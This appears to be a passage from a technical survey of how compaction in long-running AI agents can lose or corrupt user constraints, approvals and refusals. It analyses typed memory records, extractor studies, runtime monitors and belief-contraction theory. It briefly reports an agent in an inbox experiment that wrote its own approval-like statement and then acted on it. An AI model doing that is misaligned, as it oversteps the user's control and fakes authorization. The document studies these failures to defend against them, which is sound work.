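The user wanted nothing to go out without approval, but this record leaves out the approval and so amounts to an outright ban. The scope could include the missing part ("all email the user has not approved"), but a program needs a field it can check to determine when a rule stops applying. The record therefore needs a tenth field, the *release condition*, which must specify exactly what it releases. When the user approves the contract, the assistant may send the contract, but the rule still applies to the next outside email.

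The eleventh field is the *author*. The evidence field points to the original message, but after compaction the agent often can't open that message to see who wrote it. The agent needs to know this because an approval lifts the ban only if it comes from the user, not from a colleague. In the inbox experiment, one agent wrote an approval-like statement itself and then acted on it. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026) identifies this as a general weakness of plain-text memory, which obscures where an item came from and what authority it has. A system that stored sources explicitly did better on two tests of long-term memory.

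Ding and colleagues propose their own record, with fields for authority, the chain of sources, and whether an item can be revised, replaced or left to fade. The last field comes close to a release condition but doesn't specify the event that would end the commitment. Only 72 of the 435 works in the survey deal with what authorises a stored item to influence an action, fewer than for any other property the survey tracks.

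### The contract as a set of records

Suppose the contract example goes on for a few more messages. After the user's rule (message 1) and request (message 2), the assistant declines to send the contract for now and promises to ask again once the user has read it. Then a colleague writes, "Fine by me, send it." Leaving out the fields that matter less here, the list might look like this:

| Type | Content | Author | Evidence | Release condition |
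|---|---|---|---|---|
| constraint | No email to outside addresses | user | message 1 | the user approves the email in question, or withdraws the rule |
| goal | The lawyer has the contract | user | message 2 | the contract has gone out, or the user cancels |
| fact | The lawyer's address is external | address search | search result | a later search gives a different answer |
| refusal | The assistant will not send the contract yet | assistant | message 3 | the user approves the contract |
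| promise | The assistant will ask for approval again | assistant | message 3 | the assistant has asked |
| fact | The colleague has no objection | colleague | message 4 | none |
| state | The user has not approved the contract | the listing program | no approval in messages 1 to 4 | the user approves the contract |

"Refusal" and "promise" are additions to the eleven types that Trukhina and Vashkelis list, though they do advise keeping refusals as explicit entries.

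The last row is the sentence ¬a from the worked example. Unlike the other rows, it has no statement to quote, because the user never said "I have not approved this". The only evidence for it is that the history contains no approval, and nobody can check that once compaction has removed the history. An extractor that must quote a source for every entry will never produce this row, even though the prohibition depends on it. The program has to record ¬a while the full history is still available.

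### When two records match or conflict

People repeat their rules in different words, so a program must bring records into a common form before it compares them. Trukhina and Vashkelis give seven steps:

1. Standardise capital letters, punctuation, numbers and units.
2. Find negations such as "never", "without" and "avoid", and turn a negated permission into the value "false".
3. Replace different names for the same subject with one name.
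4. Do the same for predicates.
5. Convert values such as dates and counts to a fixed format.
6. Work out the scope from the surrounding text, or use a default.
7. Attach the source passage, a confidence score and a risk score.

Steps 3 and 4 are the difficult ones. A fixed list of synonyms is easy to inspect but fails on any phrase that isn't in it. A language model can match new phrases but may report a match that isn't there.

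Each record a then gets an identity key made from four of its fields:

id(a) = norm(type, subject, predicate, scope)

where norm stands for these steps. Two records are equivalent if their keys are the same and their values are equivalent. They conflict if their keys are the same and their values are incompatible. "Nothing external without my OK" and "check with me before you email outsiders" should thus end up as one record, and "outside email is fine" should conflict with it.

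These tests miss a lot. The key doesn't include modality, so a record weakened from "must" to "should" still counts as equivalent if its type stays the same. The key does include scope, so if the user later says "you can always email the lawyer", the new record's narrower scope gives it a different key. The program then finds no conflict with the general rule and cannot identify the new record as an exception to it.

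The tests also compare only two records at a time. In the worked example, m (sending is permitted) is consistent with each of e, ¬a and r alone, and contradicts them only when all three are combined. The Brazilian legislature faced the same situation with its capital. Finding such a conflict requires checking the whole list for logical consistency, which the record format does not provide.

### Eight kinds of error

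Trukhina and Vashkelis also classify the ways in which compression can damage a commitment. In the contract example, the errors could look like this:

| Error | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | A commitment disappears | The rule about outside email is missing |
| Weakening | A firm rule becomes vague | "Be careful with outside email" |
| Mutation | A value changes | One letter of the lawyer's address is wrong |
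| Polarity flip | A negation disappears or reverses | "The user has approved" |
| Scope error | A commitment attaches to the wrong thing | The rule covers contracts only |
| Temporal or decision error | An outdated or rejected choice returns | The contract goes to a lawyer the user has since replaced |
| Hallucinated commitment | A false requirement appears | "The contract must go out by Friday" |
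| Safety-boundary erasure | A refusal, policy limit or privacy condition disappears | The assistant's refusal to send is missing |

The table of possible worlds shows why a polarity flip is worse than an omission or a weakening. Omitting or weakening a sentence only makes more worlds possible, so the agent is less certain than it should be, and a cautious agent might still ask. A polarity flip rules out the actual world. Replacing ¬a with a leaves only worlds 1 and 2, and the agent has no reason to ask because its memory contains an approval. An evaluation that only checks for missing commitments would not detect an invented one.

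The program can also get the two added fields wrong. If it lists the user as the author of the colleague's "Fine by me", the result is as bad as a polarity flip. If it drops the release condition, the refusal may stay in force after the user approves.

### Falling back to the original wording

Trukhina and Vashkelis keep the user's own words when confidence in the extraction is low. They compute confidence as a weighted sum of five checks. These are whether an exact passage supports the record (weighted 0.30), whether independent extractors agree (0.25), whether a decoder can recover the record from the compressed text (0.20), whether the format is valid (0.15), and whether the source contains an obvious cue, such as a number or a negation (0.10).

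The program then applies these rules in order. It always keeps a safety-related record together with its source passage, and if its detectors give conflicting results about whether a record is safety-related, it treats the record as safety-related. If confidence is below 0.50 and the commitment is important, it keeps the whole message. If confidence is below 0.70, it adds the source passage, and it does the same for any remaining record with a risk score above 0.70. It may heavily abbreviate only unimportant records with a risk score below 0.25. The weights and thresholds are illustrative, and Trukhina and Vashkelis recommend tuning them on real data.

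The principle is sound even if the numbers are guesses. Suppose the user had answered the assistant with "Looks fine, more or less". That might be an approval, but a record would have to list it as either yes or no. Keeping the user's exact words leaves the question open until the assistant can ask whether they approve.

### How well extraction works

The best evidence comes from the separate extractor that Wang and colleagues built. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads each user message as it arrives and adds any new side constraint to a list with a short supporting quotation. It also receives the assistant's previous message, only to interpret phrases such as "do that going forward", and the existing list, only to avoid duplicates. At compaction, the software appends the list to the summary. Reading the user's messages in a history of 100,000 tokens took at most 13 seconds.

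| Type of history | Constraints on the list | Compliance, summary only | Compliance, summary and list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent sessions | 93.7% | 54.4% | 96.2% |
| Research tasks | 95.1% | 53.7% | 96.3% |
| Chats | 90.3% | 53.9% | 93.4% |

Wang and colleagues used questions with two possible answers to measure compliance, so the figures for the summary alone are barely better than guessing. With the list, compliance was close to the level they got when they placed the constraint itself after the summary. The extractor did worst on action constraints, which cover sending and deleting things, scoring 88% on average and 83% in chats. It did best on preferences, at 97%.

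The test was fairly easy because each of the 15 hand-written constraints in the standard set-up began with "For the rest of this session", and the extractor is prompted to look for just this kind of persistence. It checks whether an instruction would still apply if the user raised an unrelated question several turns later. "Don't act until I tell you to", from the inbox experiment, could well fail that check, since it concerns a single task. When in doubt, the extractor discards the candidate, which is the wrong default for protecting commitments. Trukhina and Vashkelis would instead keep the original message, and Salle and colleagues told their model to include doubtful cases for a person to judge.

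The extractor also skips background facts and everything that reaches the agent through tools, so it would probably find only the first of the seven records in the contract example. It only adds to its list, so the assistant may keep following a rule that the user has withdrawn.

Keeping a list up to date is much harder than adding to it. *StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on conversations in which users added, changed and withdrew formatting rules. When the model was asked to write out the current state of all the rules before each answer, its list was exactly right 0.3% of the time. It followed 59% of the active rules, compared with 79% when it answered without writing the list. It left rules out, invented others from the content of the task, and never listed a withdrawn one. A trained version got the list right in 92% of turns with familiar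 kinds of rules, but in only about half when a third of the kinds were new. An exact match is a much stricter standard than the one Wang and colleagues applied, but the gap suggests that developers should not leave the whole inventory to a small model during compaction.

Varshney and Yadav also found that showing an agent withdrawn rules can make it more likely to follow them, even when the list correctly marks them as withdrawn. The untrained model followed withdrawn rules 38% of the time when they were listed under a heading with instructions not to follow them, and 15% of the time when the list contained only active rules. The program should therefore record that a rule has ended but leave the rule out of the text the agent reads.

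The evidence for typed records is thin. Trukhina and Vashkelis marked 12 to 15 important commitments by hand in each of five example tasks, wrote several compressed versions, and scored those versions themselves. Free prose kept 61% of the commitments, while typed records and carefully structured prose kept all of them. They describe the study as a design probe, and they did not run an extractor, so it cannot show whether a program would have found the commitments. The structured prose was also about as short as their compact notation, so the argument for typed records is that a program can compare and check them, rather than that they save space.

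### Constraints that nobody stated

If a commitment is missing from the inventory, no later step can protect it. Chen proposes copying rules unchanged into the context after every compaction, but notes that this works only for rules that someone can extract and quote. Neither this method nor the extractors cover implicit constraints, so the retention rates above 90% apply only to what users said explicitly.

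Much of what binds an assistant is never said. The user in the contract example would presumably not want the lawyer to receive a draft with internal comments still in the margin, but few people would think to mention it. Language models are unreliable at adding such constraints to the list. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, asked models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, and most recommended walking, although the car has to be there. They then compared pairs of questions that differed only in whether a hidden constraint applied. Ordinary accuracy scores had overstated how well all ten models handled these constraints, because a model can get many such questions right by choosing the cautious option. The models missed some constraints and applied others that did not exist, so a model that adds unstated commitments to the list will probably also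 invent some.

*Operative Contexts* recommends letting users inspect and correct the information that actually guides an agent. A user who read the seven records would quickly notice if the colleague's message was recorded as an approval. The missing entry about the margin comments is harder to spot, because the user and the program both left it out as too obvious to write down.

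## Deciding what must survive and how much room it needs

A complete list of commitments may be too long to carry through every compaction, so a program needs a way to decide which entries to drop. It should judge each entry by how much the entry affects what the agent may do later, not by how important it sounds. In the contract example, the lawyer's address looks like a detail, but the ban on sending depends on it.

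### When two histories can share a memory

Many different histories can have the same summary, and an agent that reads only the summary will treat them all alike. This is harmless if they all leave the agent with the same permissions. A program may therefore compress two histories to the same memory only if they permit the same actions in every possible future.

A history is a sequence of events, such as messages, tool results and the agent's own actions. A policy determines which actions the agent may take after each history. If w is a sequence of further events, hw is the history h followed by w. Two histories g and h are *interchangeable* if, for every w, the policy permits the same next actions after gw as after hw. Since w can be empty, the policy must also permit the same actions immediately after g as after h.

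The words "for every w" cause most of the difficulty. Suppose that in history g the user has said that nothing may go to an outside address without approval, while in history h the firm's legal department has banned the contract from leaving the building. The assistant may not send the contract in either case, so the summary "do not send the contract" is correct for both. If the user then approves, the assistant may send it after g but not after h, so an assistant with only that summary will get one of the two cases wrong. The summary {e, ¬a, ¬m} from the first worked example has the same fault. It passed the test of possible worlds because that test covers only the present.

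An agent that forgot everything and refused every request would never break a prohibition, but it would fail the criterion too, because it would have lost its permissions.

In the late 1950s, the mathematicians John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved a theorem about how much memory a machine needs to recognise a pattern in a string of symbols. Applied to histories, the Myhill-Nerode theorem implies that the smallest safe memory has exactly one state for each class of interchangeable histories. The argument is short:

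- Fewer states are not enough. Two histories from different classes would then share a state. Some continuation w separates them, but the machine is in the same state after w either way, so it makes the same decision for both and one of the decisions is wrong.
- One state per class is enough. If g and h are interchangeable, they stay interchangeable after the same further event, because whatever follows that event was already among the possible continuations of g and h. The machine can therefore work out its next state from its current state and the new event, without the history.

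With k classes, the memory needs log₂ k bits, rounded up. If there are infinitely many classes, no memory of fixed size will do.

Fong (2004), in *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History*, uses the same idea for software that watches a program and blocks forbidden accesses. Fong requires that if two histories produce the same memory, they still do after the same event is added to both. Compaction meets this condition more or less automatically, since each new summary depends only on the previous one and on what has happened since. But it doesn't check that the histories it merges permit the same actions.

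### Fifteen competing clients

Suppose a consultancy works for 15 competing clients. An agent there may open any client's file first, but after that it may not open any other client's file. This is a small instance of a policy from the financial world that Brewer and Nash expressed mathematically in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989). Under that policy, an analyst who has seen one oil company's confidential data may not see a competitor's.

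Any two histories in which the agent has opened client 3's file are interchangeable, because they permit the same actions from then on, no matter which documents it read, in what order, or over how many months. A history in which it has opened client 7's file instead belongs to a different class, because the agent must then refuse a request for client 3's file. A history in which it has opened nothing belongs to a third. That makes 16 classes, one for each client and one for "nothing yet". Four bits have 16 possible values, so they can replace a history of any length.

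Brewer and Nash's own record is much larger. It is a table with a row for every user and a column for every document, and it marks which documents each user has opened. If each of the 15 clients has 200 documents, a single agent's row has 3,000 entries. However, Brewer and Nash prove that a user can have access to at most one company's data in each group of competitors, so most combinations of entries never occur. With several groups, the numbers of states multiply. In their example of three groups of three companies, the agent has opened either nothing or one company's data in each group, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 states, which take 6 bits to record.

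These bits cover only permissions. To do useful work, the agent will presumably also need what it has read in client 3's file. The criterion gives the minimum number of bits for the commitments, and anything else the task requires is additional.

Refusals may not need to be stored separately. If the agent requests client 7's file after opening client 3's, the software refuses and leaves the state unchanged, because the record that client 3's file was opened is enough to refuse a second request. Fong's monitors therefore record only granted accesses. A refusal must be stored separately when nothing else in memory would lead to it again, as when a colleague denies access without giving a reason.

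### Rules that refer to the past

Fong studies what a monitor can enforce if it records which accesses have happened but not their order. That record is enough to enforce the Chinese Wall and several other established security policies. Under one of them, a program that has opened a network connection is treated as a browser and may no longer read the user's files, and a program that has read those files is treated as an editor and may no longer open a connection.

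Remembering only the set of past events is not enough for approvals. If a user approves the contract, withdraws the approval and then approves again, the set is {approve, withdraw}, the same as before the second approval. Fong's remedy is to let new events erase old ones, so a withdrawal removes the approval and a new approval removes the withdrawal. A set-based memory that can erase entries can therefore enforce some rules that an accumulate-only memory cannot. The constraint extractor that Wang and colleagues built only accumulates entries.

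Erasing does not help with every rule. Two kinds of event can form eight sequences of length three, but the monitor has only four sets to store them in. At least two sequences must share a set, so the monitor will fail on any rule that treats all eight differently, whatever it erases.

A more general method is to start from the rule and derive the memory it needs. Havelund and Roşu, in *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties*, do this for rules in past-time temporal logic, a logic with expressions such as "previously" and "since". They developed it at NASA to check running programs. In their notation, the rule about the contract could be

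send → [approve, withdraw)

which means that if the assistant sends the contract now, the user has approved it at some point and has not withdrawn the approval since. The part in brackets looks as though it requires a search through the whole history, but one can compute it from its own previous value:

now = (before or approve) and not withdraw

A monitor only has to carry this one value forward, here with 1 for true and 0 for false:

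| Event | Before | Now | May the assistant send? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks for the contract to go out | 0 | 0 | no |
| A colleague writes "Fine by me" | 0 | 0 | no |
| The user approves | 0 | 1 | yes |
| The assistant does 300 steps of other work | 1 | 1 | yes |
| The user withdraws the approval | 1 | 0 | no |

In the basic version of the method, the monitor stores two bits for each part of the rule, one for the previous event and one for the current event. The rule above has five parts (the whole rule, "send", the expression in brackets, "approve" and "withdraw"), so it needs 10 bits. Havelund and Roşu observe that the monitor only has to keep one bit per temporal operator from one event to the next. This reduces their example from 18 bits to 3, and the contract rule to the single bit in the table. None of these figures depends on the length of the history.

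The monitor depends on events being labelled correctly. In the second row of the table, the bit stays at 0 only because the software doesn't count a colleague's consent as the user's approval. A language model would probably have to make that judgement, and if it gets the label wrong, the logic will preserve the mistake.

### Databases that discard their past

An assistant that handles many documents needs more than one bit, because the user approves each document separately. It needs a table of the documents that are currently approved. *Efficient checking of temporal integrity constraints using bounded history encoding* (Chomicki, 1995) shows how to derive such tables from the rules of a database. The database updates the tables after each change and can then check its rules without storing earlier states. The tables hold less information than the full history, so they cannot answer every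 question about the past.

Toman's *Logical Data Expiration* extends this from rules to questions in general. A scheme for discarding data has three parts: a starting memory, a procedure that updates the memory when something new happens, and a translation of each original question into one about the memory. The translated question must get the same answer from the memory as the original would from the full history, however the history continues. Compaction has the first two parts but nothing like the third, because nobody specifies which questions the summary must still be able to answer.

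In Toman's main example, a university records which students assist with which courses each term and wants to know who has assisted with the same course at least twice. It can discard the old records if it keeps one table of the student and course pairs seen so far and another of the students who have already assisted with a course more than once. The size of these tables depends on the number of students and courses, not the number of terms.

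An agent can drop an item if it cannot affect any future answer or if another item leads to the same answer. Most methods rely on the first reason, but Toman shows that the second is what keeps the memory from growing with the history. If a user has approved the same contract in 20 messages, every message is relevant, but the agent needs to keep only one. A summariser that checks only whether each message is still relevant would keep all 20.

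Some rules have no fixed limit on the memory they need. Toman gives the example of checking whether one thing has happened more often than another. If an agent may not send more emails than it has received, it must track the difference, which can grow without bound. In practice this is hardly a problem, since 20 bits are enough to count to a million. If the rule itself contains a limit, the memory it needs is limited too. An agent that may spend at most $100 in total, in whole dollars, has 101 possible states and needs 7 bits.

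A fixed limit on memory can still be large. Suppose an agent has 15 files and may never open exactly the same set of them on two different days. It needs one bit for each of the 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible sets to record which ones it has used, and each additional file doubles that number. For an expressive query language, no general procedure can find the smallest memory that is enough. Such a procedure would have to recognise every query that can never have an answer, because the agent could discard its whole history for those queries, and this problem is undecidable. Real systems therefore have to keep somewhat more than they need.

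Robotics researchers know the problem as *progression*. In the situation calculus, a logic for describing change, a robot starts with a description of the world's initial state, and each later state results from the actions since then. To find out whether a door is open, the robot can reason through all those actions, which takes longer as they accumulate, or it can update the description after every action and discard the old one. Fangzhen Lin and Raymond Reiter, who worked out the theory in the 1990s, required the new description to support the same conclusions about the present and the future as the old description and the action together. Variable forgetting removes the outdated values.

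Lin and Reiter found that first-order logic, the logic of "every" and "some", cannot always express the updated description. The update may require second-order logic, which can assert that some property exists without naming it. The new description then amounts to "there was some earlier arrangement of the world from which the present one follows", so it still refers to the past. No general procedure can derive all the consequences of such sentences. First-order logic is enough in some restricted cases, for instance when the robot has complete information about everything that can change. With a fixed, finite stock of basic sentences, as in the contract example, an exact update always exists.

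Another way to keep progression manageable is to limit how much the robot knows at any one time. In *Forgetting in Action*, Rajaratnam, Levesque and colleagues (2014) propose deliberate forgetting to stay within such a limit. Their robot finds a locked door, downloads the code for the keypad, opens the door and then forgets the code, though it still remembers having looked it up. Forgetting the code is safe by the criterion above, but only because nothing in their description of the world can close the door again. If someone could close it, histories with different codes would no longer be interchangeable, and the robot would have to keep the code.

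### When nobody knows the next question

So far the policy has determined which questions the agent must be able to answer from memory. A user can also ask about anything else that came up in a session. Tirmazi and colleagues model this as a game in which the compactor must finalize its output before an opponent chooses the question.

Compacting a history can be modelled as either of two games. In the Context Selection Game, the history is a collection of items, each with a size, and the compactor keeps some of them, up to a total size B, for example by dropping the oldest messages. In the Context Generation Game, the compactor writes any message of length B or less, such as a summary, which may include text that appears nowhere in the history. A reader then answers a question from that message alone. The question comes either from a known probability distribution or from an adversary who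 cannot see the compactor's output. With an adversary, the compactor must keep the expected error low for every possible history and question.

Their main theorem connects the second game to communication complexity, the study of how many bits people must exchange to solve a problem together. In the one-way version, Alice and Bob each know something the other does not, and Bob must answer a question after receiving a single message from Alice. The theorem is that the smallest budget that lets a compactor keep its error below a given level equals the length of the shortest message that lets Bob keep his error below that level. The proof mostly translates terms: the history is what Alice knows, the question is what Bob knows, and the summary is the message. If no errors are acceptable, the result agrees with counting classes, because two histories need different messages if they give different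 answers to at least one possible question.

The theorem is useful because mathematicians have already worked out the minimum length of Alice's message for many kinds of question. Those lower limits apply to every compactor, including future models. Upper limits are less helpful because they show that a short encoding exists, but not that a language model could write or read it.

Tirmazi and colleagues give an example in which compression saves almost no space. An agent has recorded which outside software packages a project uses, and the user wants to know whether any of them are on a list of packages with known security flaws. That list could consist of any single package, so the summary must show, for every possible package, whether the project uses it. This takes about as much room as storing the names of all the packages the project uses. An approximate record doesn't help much. If it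 wrongly reports a match for 1% of packages, a check against 100 packages the project doesn't use will produce at least one false match 63% of the time.

They also prove that rewriting can need less room than selecting. Suppose the history contains some subset of 1,024 possible items, and the task is to report which ones. Each item's name takes 10 bits. A generator rewrites the history, so it can write a checklist with one bit per possible item, or 1,024 bits in all. A selector can only keep or drop items in the history. To answer correctly every time, it must keep a different selection for each possible history. There are as many selections as histories, so it must use every selection, including the one with all 1,024 items, which takes 10,240 bits. For n possible items, the selector needs log₂ n times as much room as the generator.

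The theorem does not show that agents should summarise everything, because it compares the best possible generator with the best possible selector, and a language model is not the best possible generator. Selecting whole messages also cannot turn "the user has not approved" into "the user has approved", an advantage that a count of bits leaves out. Deleting individual tokens is also a form of selection, but it can cause this reversal by dropping "not".

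The theorem does not cover an adversary who reads the summary before choosing the question, as an attacker looking for a lost rule might. It also covers only one round of compaction, which is the most favourable case because later rounds can only lose more.

### A test with 15,000 items

The theoretical minimum space needed to answer one kind of question, whether a given item was on a list, is known precisely enough to compare a real product against it. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service, running on Claude Opus 4.8, a list of 15,000 web addresses from a public collection, which took up about 500,000 tokens. In the prompt, they explained that the summary would be used only to check whether particular addresses had been on the list, and they allowed any representation. They then asked about 200 addresses, half of them from the list, and ran the whole test three times.

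The error rates were 50.5%, 53.5% and 55.5%, no better than guessing. The model was wrong only 2% of the time when the full list stayed in the context, so compaction caused the errors. The summaries were about 14,000 bits (1,800 characters) long. They contained a general description of the list (fake PayPal pages, Canadian hockey, genealogy sites) and a plan to judge each address by whether it seemed to fit that description.

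No summary of that length could have done well. At just under one bit per address, even the best possible encoding of an arbitrary list would be wrong about a quarter of the time. Reducing false alarms to 1% would take about 100,000 bits, seven times as much as the model wrote. But a standard data structure of the same size as the summary would have been wrong in only about a third of cases, so the service also used its space poorly.

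This result comes from one product on one unusual task, since few people would use a prose summary to store thousands of arbitrary strings. The failure is still relevant to commitments because a model that cannot keep the individual items keeps a general description of them instead. An agent that has only a description of typical refusals will guess whether a new request resembles them.

### A register of 1,000 refused requests

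Suppose an assistant has refused 1,000 requests and must recognise each one if it comes up again. Missing one could lead to a forbidden action. If the assistant mistakes a new request for a refused one, it only asks the user an unnecessary question, so a false alarm rate of 1% may be acceptable.

For N arbitrary items, no misses and a false-alarm rate of ε, the minimum is N log₂(1/ε) bits. Here that is

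1,000 × log₂ 100 ≈ 6,644 bits

or about 830 bytes. A *Bloom filter*, the standard data structure for this purpose, needs about 1.44 times as much, which comes to 9,585 bits or 1.2 kilobytes. It is a row of bits that all start at 0. To store a request, a program feeds the text into several hash functions, which are formulas that turn any text into a seemingly random position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. Seven functions are about right for this size. To check a request, the program computes its seven positions and looks at them. If any of the bits is 0, the request is definitely not in the register. If all seven are 1, it probably is, although other requests may happen to have set the same bits.

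The filter never misses a stored request, because a bit set to 1 stays 1. For the same reason, an ordinary filter cannot remove a request when the user lifts a refusal. It also does not store reasons or release conditions.

The filter's main weakness for an assistant is that it matches only exact text. "Send the contract to the lawyer" and "Forward the agreement to outside counsel" map to unrelated positions, so the filter will almost always treat the second as new. It guarantees only that it won't miss a repeat of the same string, but the assistant needs that guarantee for any request with the same meaning. A program could first convert each request into a standard form, such as the identity key that Trukhina and Vashkelis propose, and store that. The filter would then miss paraphrases that the conversion failed to recognise.

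A language model also cannot be expected to compute hash functions itself, so the filter would have to be a separate tool that the software checks before each action. Tirmazi and colleagues leave open whether a model could reliably decode such a structure if it were placed in the context with instructions. Outside the context, saving a few kilobytes matters little, so a developer could store the 1,000 requests in full. At 20 tokens each, they would take up 20,000 tokens, which is a lot to include in every call but very little to store on a disk.

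The minimum of 6,644 bits also applies only if the requests have nothing in common. If the assistant refused all 1,000 because they involved outside addresses and the user had not approved them, it needs only that rule and a record of approvals to refuse them again, however they are worded. The register needs to hold only the refusals that do not follow from anything else in memory.

### What has to be known in advance

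All these savings depend on knowing the policy and the range of future requests. If users may ask anything about the past, the agent can't discard any of it. Toman derives this from the fact that first-order questions can describe any finite database completely. Any two different histories therefore give different answers to some question, so the agent can't treat them as equivalent.

Users rarely state an assistant's full policy, and no one could list the classes of interchangeable histories for unstated expectations. For explicit rules, a developer can at least go through the likely continuations (approval, withdrawal, a new lawyer, a second contract) and check whether the memory would still lead to the right decision after each.

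It is safer to keep two histories distinct when it is unclear whether they are interchangeable, because a wrong merger cannot be undone once the original history is gone. Fong proves that a monitor that draws finer distinctions can enforce every policy that a coarser one can, so the only drawback of an unnecessary distinction is the room it takes.

Policies also change. Toman describes a database that keeps its last five states until its owners decide to keep ten. The five earlier states are already gone, so the new policy takes full effect only after five more steps. Brewer and Nash discuss a firm in which each analyst has a fixed list of the companies they may work on. If one analyst falls ill and management wants a colleague to take over work on a company, management can't tell from the list whether this is allowed, because it shows what the colleague was permitted to open, not what they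 opened.

The 4 bits for the 15 clients would also be too few if the consultancy decided next year that a conflict of interest ends 12 months after an agent last opened a client's file. The agent would know which client it had worked for but not when. To apply the new rule, it would need to have recorded the date before the rule existed.

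## Removing one belief: contraction and the recovery postulate

Once a program has decided to remove an entry from its memory, deleting the line may not be enough, because other lines may imply the same thing. There may also be several ways to remove it, each with different side effects. In AGM theory, removing a belief is called contraction, and Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson laid down six basic postulates for it.

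### The six basic postulates

In the table, K is the belief set before the removal, K ÷ p is what remains after the agent gives up p, and Cn(∅) contains the logical truths, which follow from anything. The sign ∉ means "is not in", and ⊆ means "is contained in".

| Postulate | In symbols | In words | What it asks of a memory step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ÷ p = Cn(K ÷ p) | The result contains all that follows from it | Judge a memory by what it implies as well as by its lines |
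| Success | If p ∉ Cn(∅), then p ∉ Cn(K ÷ p) | Unless p is a logical truth, it no longer follows | Remove enough that the other lines do not imply p either |
| Inclusion | K ÷ p ⊆ K | Nothing new comes in | Add no guesses, tasks or approvals |
| Vacuity | If p ∉ Cn(K), then K ÷ p = K | If p did not follow before, nothing changes | Leave the memory alone if it never implied p |
| Extensionality | If p ↔ q ∈ Cn(∅), then K ÷ p = K ÷ q | Equivalent sentences have the same effect | Give the same result however someone words the request |
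| Recovery | K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p | Adding p back restores every original belief | Lose nothing that would not return with p |

Ordinary compaction violates inclusion whenever the summariser adds a next step that it only guessed. A language model may well violate extensionality too, by writing different summaries for two requests that mean the same thing.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records doubts about success and inclusion. Success may be too strict because a reasoner may refuse to give up some beliefs that are not logical truths, and a developer might want an agent to treat an important constraint this way. Inclusion may be too strict because people usually give up a belief after learning something new, which should then be added to their beliefs. For example, if the user writes "I may have approved this already", the assistant should give up its belief that the user has not approved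 and also record the message.

Recovery is meant to prevent needless losses that the other five postulates allow. In *Iterated revision and the axiom of recovery*, Chopra, Ghose and Meyer describe an operation that keeps only logical truths whenever it has to remove a belief. An agent that forgot this much each time would still satisfy closure, success, inclusion, vacuity and extensionality.

Gärdenfors proposed in 1982 that a reasoner who gives up a belief and then accepts it again should get all the old beliefs back (quoted in *Studies on Brutal Contraction and Severe Withdrawal*, 2016). Everyday cases often work like this. In an example from Chopra and colleagues, someone who plans to see a film realises that their wallet is at home, then finds a twenty in their pocket and returns to the original plan.

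### Building a contraction from remainders

To lose as little as possible, one can look for the largest parts of K that do not imply p. These are the *remainders*, and K ⊥ p is the set of all of them. Adding anything else from K to a remainder would make it imply p. In terms of possible worlds, each remainder of a belief set makes exactly one more world possible, and p is false in that world.

There are usually several remainders, so the theory assumes a selection function γ that picks the best ones. *Partial meet contraction* keeps what all the selected remainders have in common:

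K ÷ p = ⋂ γ(K ⊥ p)

Contraction is called maxichoice if γ always selects a single remainder, and full meet if γ always selects all of them. If p is a logical truth, there are no remainders and K stays as it is.

In their *representation theorem*, Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson proved that an operation on a belief set is a partial meet contraction if and only if it satisfies all six postulates. Every partial meet contraction is therefore acceptable by the theory's standards, however bad its choice of remainders.

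With three basic sentences, the remainders can be listed by hand. In general, Almeida and Casals note, the computation is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Instructions such as "don't act until I tell you to" also require a logic of time. Gaißer, Klumpp and Ribeiro (2026) prove in *Constructive Preference Relations* that, for one such logic, no general procedure can check whether a given order of preference will always lead to a successful contraction, so they construct orders that always do.

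### Two ways to give up the same prohibition

Suppose the user in the contract example writes, "I may have cleared the contract already, not sure." This gives the assistant a reason to stop believing ¬m (sending is not permitted) but no reason to believe m, so it has to contract by ¬m.

At this point only world 4 is possible, where e is true (the address is external), a is false (the user has not approved) and m is false. The assistant must admit at least one world in which m is true. There are four of these, worlds 1, 3, 5 and 7, and so there are four remainders. The table shows what is left after three of the possible choices:

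| Worlds added | What the assistant still believes | Is rule r still there? | After adding ¬m back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (e, a and m all true) | e ∧ (a ↔ m) | yes | everything returns |
| 3 (e true, a false, m true) | e ∧ ¬a | no | everything returns |
| 1, 3, 5 and 7 | ¬m → (e ∧ ¬a) | no | everything returns |

If the assistant adds world 1, it believes that the address is external and that it may send the contract if and only if the user has approved. It therefore has to find out whether the user has. If it adds world 3, it is still sure that the user has not approved, but it no longer has a rule requiring approval. Both choices satisfy all six postulates. Adding ¬m back excludes world 1 or world 3 again and leaves only world 4, so recovery does not distinguish the safe removal from the unsafe one.

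Recovery doesn't even prevent large losses. Full meet contraction, in the last row, satisfies it but retains almost nothing. Fermé (1999), in *Revising the AGM Postulates*, asks how recovery can guarantee minimal change when it allows both maxichoice contraction, which keeps too much, and full meet contraction, which keeps too little.

A selection function may choose any non-empty set of the four worlds, which gives 15 possible results. In the eight that include world 3, the agent loses the rule. A ranking of beliefs can determine which worlds to add, but the six postulates do not include one.

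A recent theory of messages like the user's also gives the result in the last row. In *Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, Belardinelli and Zhang (2026) study announcements that a sentence *might* be false. In their example, Alice believes that she locked her office, and Bob tells her that the door might be open. After such an announcement, someone who believed the sentence treats every world in which it is false as possible. This suits Alice, whose only belief in question is about the door, but the assistant would lose the rule along with the prohibition.

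The result with world 1 has a less obvious fault. It contains a → m, which means that if the user has approved, sending is permitted. Nobody said this. It followed from the original memory only because ¬a did, since an "if" sentence is true whenever its condition is false. Once the assistant gives up ¬a, a → m is no longer trivial, and any approval will permit the assistant to send the contract. Inclusion does not prevent this because a → m was already in K.

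### Acting before the belief returns

Recovery also applies only once someone puts the lost sentence back, and it places no limit on what the agent does before then. If the assistant has lost rule r, it may send the contract. Adding ¬m an hour later restores all its beliefs, but the lawyer still has the contract. In many cases nobody will add anything, because neither the user nor the agent knows that something is missing.

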